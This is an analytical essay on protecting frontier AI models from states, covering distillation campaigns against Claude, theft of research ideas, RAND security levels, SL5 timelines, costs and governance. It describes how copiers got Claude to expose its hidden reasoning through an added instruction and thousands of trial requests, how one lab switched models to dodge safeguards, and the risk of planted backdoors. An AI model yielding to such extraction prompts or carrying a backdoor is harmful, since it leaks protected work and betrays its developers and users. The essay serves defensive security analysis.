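In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and CISA (the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency) accused Chinese companies of distilling US companies' AI models on an industrial scale. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies consider distillation the core of these companies' strategy and think the Chinese government probably knew about it.

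The same month, Anthropic published figures for campaigns against its own models. The last column is based on the assumption that activity "between May and July" covered all three months.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
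| Zhipu (Z.AI) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

Alibaba's total is about 15,000 times the 10,000 transcripts that Anthropic treats as roughly enough for a successful attack. Alibaba's campaign used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts at its peak.

The companies particularly wanted Claude's reasoning, the working it writes before answering, because that teaches another model how to solve problems. Anthropic normally hides the full reasoning. Alibaba added an instruction to every request that made Claude write out its reasoning as part of the answer. Another lab tried more than 12,000 different requests to see which would reveal the reasoning, then used the successful ones in a larger campaign.

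Anthropic also found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and saved its answers for training. The customers thought they were using a Chinese model.

These accusations come from interested parties, including Anthropic, which competes with the companies it names. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, published before the agencies' warning, called the allegations unproven and objected to using them to ban Chinese models. The warning also lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek had copied by mid-2025, though OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August of that year.

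Even so, the main accusation is probably right. The agencies and Anthropic both name DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax and Z.AI, and Anthropic describes the methods in detail. It is harder to tell how much of these companies' progress came from distillation, because they have also made their own research advances.

Distillation is hard to stop. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage doubts that a lab can prevent it without making its product less useful. The agencies advise labs to slightly alter their answers to suspected copiers, but this would also harm honest customers suspected by mistake.

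### Stealing the research behind a model

A state could also steal a lab's research ideas. In a July 2026 RAND study of such theft, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call these ideas "algorithmic insights", meaning the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper.

Such ideas are valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a state that stole two years' worth of ideas could train an equally good model with about an eighth of the computing power it would otherwise need.

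Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal ideas. They took 38 from RAND's earlier work on model weights and added six, including watching someone's screen, getting secrets from former employees and drawing secrets out in conversation. The 20 experts they consulted were most worried about spying through people. Some methods work even for amateurs because they depend on the lab's mistakes.

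The report sets out five levels of protection for ideas, matched to the same five categories of attacker as RAND's levels for weights. Each level divides the research more strictly:

- Level 1 adds little to the basic measures for protecting weights.
- At level 2, teams share sensitive research only with people who need it.
- Level 3 sorts the research into formal compartments, each with a list of people who may see it, and bans personal devices for AI research.
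- Level 4 separates the compartments with encryption. It also restricts travel and remote work, and requires staff to report certain relationships.
- At level 5, nobody may work in more than one of the most secret compartments. All work on the protected ideas happens at approved sites, possibly with living quarters for staff.

These rules are especially awkward for AI research, which often requires combining ideas from several areas. The experts mostly agreed about levels 1 and 2. At the higher levels, those with a background in ordinary cybersecurity questioned whether measures such as soundproofing and shielded rooms were worth the money, while most of those from intelligence thought them essential.

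Whether society benefits from keeping such ideas secret is a separate question, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call "highly contested". Spreading a technique could do a lot of good if it improves medical reasoning, or a lot of harm if it makes weapons easier to build.

### Why protecting the weights still helps

The routes give a state different things.

| Route | What the state gets | What it still lacks |
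|---|---|---|
| Stealing weights | The exact model, ready to run, even if the lab hasn't released it | The ability to build the next model, unless the stolen one can do the research |
| Distillation | Many of a released model's skills, in a model designed for the state's own chips | An exact copy, and anything the lab hasn't released |
| Stealing ideas | Methods it can use in every later model | A finished model, and possibly the chips, data and staff to make one |

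Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, shows how ideas differ from weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a rival that learned the technique before its publication would not have gained a model. But the rival could have improved every language model it trained afterwards.

A sceptic can argue that a state will switch to whichever route is easiest. Anthropic saw something like this when Zhipu tried to copy the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable model. Fable's safeguards spoiled the results, so Zhipu switched to an older Claude model and another American lab's best model, because it thought their safeguards were weaker.

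Switching to distillation is much harder when the lab hasn't released the model, because outsiders can't distil a model they can't use. Anthropic reports no distillation attempts against its Mythos models, which aren't open to the general public. Restricted access can still fail, as it did when contractors misused Mythos Preview. But if outsiders can't use a model, stealing the weights may be the only way to get the model itself. Weights can also reveal some of the research behind them, so protecting the weights helps protect that research.

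The claim therefore holds best for a lab's newest internal models, and a lab could get much of the benefit by reserving its strongest protection for them. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* argues for government help in securing these models. It also warns of backdoors, which a rival could not plant through distillation or by stealing ideas.

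### Can labs reach SL5 in time?

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 report, argues that if US security depended on AI systems tomorrow, the country would be years away from protecting them against states. Nevo proposes a two- to three-year national programme to get the tools ready, without requiring labs to use them immediately.

The programme would begin with a study of what an SL5 data centre needs, followed by small pilot sites that run finished models but don't train large ones. A pilot site could also house a model in an emergency, if it turned out after training to need better protection. The government would then build full-size facilities and run them with private partners, much as it runs its national laboratories. Every three months, hackers from the NSA, the military and the CIA would attack important AI systems using zero-days, break-ins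 and insiders' passwords.

The SL5 Task Force is working towards its own target of 2028 or 2029. MATS, a research training programme, reports that the team of Lisa Thiergart, the group's leader, is building mock SL5 data centres with frontier labs. The Institute for Security and Technology's profile *Lisa Thiergart* describes a goal of switching SL5 on within one to three months of a lab's decision. The six months in the draft standard is a less ambitious target.

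*AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* suggests a longer timeline, in which SL5 could need five years of research and development, but describes the problem as solvable with enough investment. Five years from the task force's founding in March 2025 would be March 2030.

Several parts take years however much a lab spends.

| Part | Why it takes so long |
|---|---|
| Buildings | They need special construction, shielding and official approval |
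| Chips | Makers have to design new protections years before production |
| Staff | Labs have to set up vetting programmes, and some checks may need new laws |
| Suppliers | Someone has to trace where components come from and find safer sources |

Chips may be the hardest of these for a lab to control. Thiergart and colleagues explain that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on the server's main processor to keep their memory private, whereas SL5 requires a chip that can protect itself even if an attacker controls the rest of the server. Another unsolved problem is that an attacker might get data out by combining permitted operations that are each harmless alone.

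Sceptics doubt that SL5 would work even with more time, because they think no lab can protect a file it uses every day from a top-priority state operation for as long as two years. States have spying techniques that RAND's lists leave out, and written rules never cover everything. Companies also tend to reject the most burdensome measures and adopt weaker ones that they describe as equivalent.

The last of these points is the most worrying because it doesn't depend on secret abilities. A lab that needs a fully isolated network but allows "limited" outside connections for convenience no longer has the isolation its plan called for.

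The point about daily use is weaker. Limits on outgoing data, together with the checks on the model's answers that Rinberg and colleagues propose, could greatly slow a theft while the model stays in use. A spy could still tamper with the equipment that enforces the limits, but the protection only has to last until the model is out of date.

Whether SL5 is achievable also depends on how much protection people expect. Suppose it gave an 85 percent chance of stopping one state's top-priority operation over two years. If three states tried independently, the chance of stopping all of them would be about 61 percent. That is not "state-proof", but it would be a large improvement for a lab that any of the three could probably steal from today.

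Timing is a bigger problem than feasibility. Anthropic thinks it plausible that its models could do the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028, according to Thiergart and colleagues. If these forecasts are right, labs would need SL5 a year or two before the task force expects it to be ready. AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks labs' safety work, says companies aren't really planning to reach SL5.

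An isolated SL5 site for internal research looks possible by 2029 if labs and governments start soon, though it would probably come late. SL5 for a public chatbot is less likely. In 2025, Thiergart considered it an open question whether a model secured to SL5 could serve outside users at all.

### Money and slower research

Nevo estimates that full-size SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars. That figure includes the data centres themselves, and Nevo doesn't separate out the extra cost of security.

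By a rough calculation, if security costs $30 billion and lowers the chance of a theft by 30 percentage points, it pays for itself only if a theft would do at least $100 billion of harm. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so the cost of replacing one couldn't justify the expense. The case for spending this much depends on larger losses, such as a lost national lead or a catastrophic attack, which are much harder to estimate.

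Slower research may be a greater burden than the expense of the buildings. Brundage warns that when a lab divides up its information, fewer people look at each problem. *Implications of the AI security gap* predicts that state-proof security would slow research a lot, including AI safety research. Thiergart thinks that the strict separation used in US government programmes would be far too costly for labs, and that government clearances take too long. She also expects engineers to refuse to move to remote data centres in the desert.

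Suppose a lab has a six-month lead, and strict security slows its research by 20 percent while its rival continues at full speed. The lab would lose 2.4 months of its lead each year, and all of it in two and a half years. Without strict security, a theft might wipe out the whole lead at once. If the chance of such a theft in the first year is 40 percent, the average loss that year is also 2.4 months. In this example, strict security protects the lead only if the risk of theft is higher than 40 percent.

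The example is too simple because security also protects against sabotage, and a theft might not erase the whole lead. But it shows why people who agree on the danger can disagree about the remedy. The RAND team found the same pattern among its experts on protecting ideas. Some wanted strong security and others stressed the expense, but neither group generally denied that it was needed or that it was expensive.

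Lost flexibility is another cost, because SL5 rules out quick exceptions when a system fails and may rule out training across distant sites.

### Secrecy, power and the race between states

Strict security leaves a small group in control of the most capable models and makes it harder for outsiders to see what that group does. If the government owns the buildings and vets the staff, it could also gain a great deal of power over the technology. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* accepts that governments probably have to be involved but warns that this "carries its own risks".

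Some security measures reduce this danger. Two-party approval can stop a thief, and it can also stop a chief executive from using a model alone, provided the executive can't choose the second person or change the rule. But these measures won't restrain a group of leaders who agree with one another, and secrecy makes such a group harder to expose.

Strong security could also reduce outside scrutiny of labs. At level 4 of RAND's scheme for protecting ideas, a lab reviews what its staff publish and tell the media. This could stop an employee from leaking a valuable technique, but managers could also use it to hide a safety problem. The scheme includes whistleblower protections starting at level 2. Outside evaluators can still test a model without being able to copy it, although at SL5 they would have to pass vetting and work under supervision.

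People also disagree about whether stronger security would speed up an arms race. A state that can't see or steal its rival's work may assume the worst and hurry, or turn to sabotage. Gekker and colleagues worry instead that theft could intensify the race because the leader would suddenly lose its advantage. A leader whose advantage is secure has more room to slow down for safety, though it may choose not to.

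Secure weights could also help rivals agree to limit AI. Each side would want proof that the other wasn't secretly training or using forbidden models. Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* how inspectors can monitor a model's use by watching the data centre that holds it, provided the weights can't leave. If copies can leak out, inspectors can never be sure they have found them all.

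Some of the same equipment could both restrict large training runs and help protect model weights. Scher and Thiergart suggest connecting a group of, for example, 128 chips by fast links while allowing only a slow connection to the outside. The chips could then run models to answer users' questions but couldn't efficiently join a large training run elsewhere. The slow connection would also make it harder to copy the weights out.

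This is a good reason to develop such security, but it doesn't show that an agreement will follow. Most of the methods in the paper need years of development, and shielded buildings also hide violations unless both sides allow inspections. Scher and Thiergart recognise that very strong security and limits on chip exports could together let the United States keep its lead without an agreement, at least for a while. If so, better security might make American leaders less interested in a deal.

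### Should governments pay, or is stopping criminals enough?

Nevo gives two reasons why labs won't voluntarily spend enough on security. First, a lab bears only part of the harm from a breach. For example, if a foreign state hid a backdoor in a model for use in wartime, the lab's profits wouldn't suffer in peacetime. Second, a lab that spends heavily on security could fall behind rivals that don't.

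AI Lab Watch adds that labs have no easy way to prove how secure they are. Each may therefore suspect the others of cutting corners, even if all have made the same promises. A legal requirement with inspections would address this better than a subsidy, because it would bind every lab and give each one evidence about the others' security.

Governments could also reward security. Thiergart suggests offering cheaper electricity, or exemptions from some building rules, to labs that reach a certain security level. Johnson (2026), in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, describes a proposal to give AI the same status as industries such as energy, which would open up federal services and resources. The proposal comes from Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants CISA to lead the work, according to SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated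 critical infrastructure* (2026). Agreeing on a leader could be difficult because the Commerce and Treasury departments already have large roles in AI policy.

Public money makes the most sense for things a lab can't easily buy, such as government-grade vetting, intelligence about foreign spies, and tests by government hackers. It is harder to justify for ordinary measures that protect a rich company's property.

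Others think that protection against criminals is enough for now. Anthropic took roughly this position in its ASL-3 standard, reasoning that a stolen model of that generation would add little to what states could already do. Brundage thinks companies are right to consider costs. Stopping criminals also prevents a different kind of harm, because a gang might sell a stolen model to anyone, while a state would probably keep it secret.

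This view was reasonable for the models of 2025 but is harder to defend as models become able to do AI research. Anthropic itself expected to need protection against states later. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes Anthropic's policy, in which the company predicted a higher standard "especially in the case of dramatic acceleration". But a lab can't wait for that acceleration before ordering a building or asking for a new chip.

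Labs can finish their defences against criminals and insiders now, which any higher security level also requires, while starting the slow parts of SL5 without yet accepting its daily restrictions. Starting early risks wasting money on buildings that a lab never needs, but it doesn't slow research in the meantime. If construction and approval take two years, a lab that wants the option of SL5 by the end of 2028 has to start by the end of 2026.
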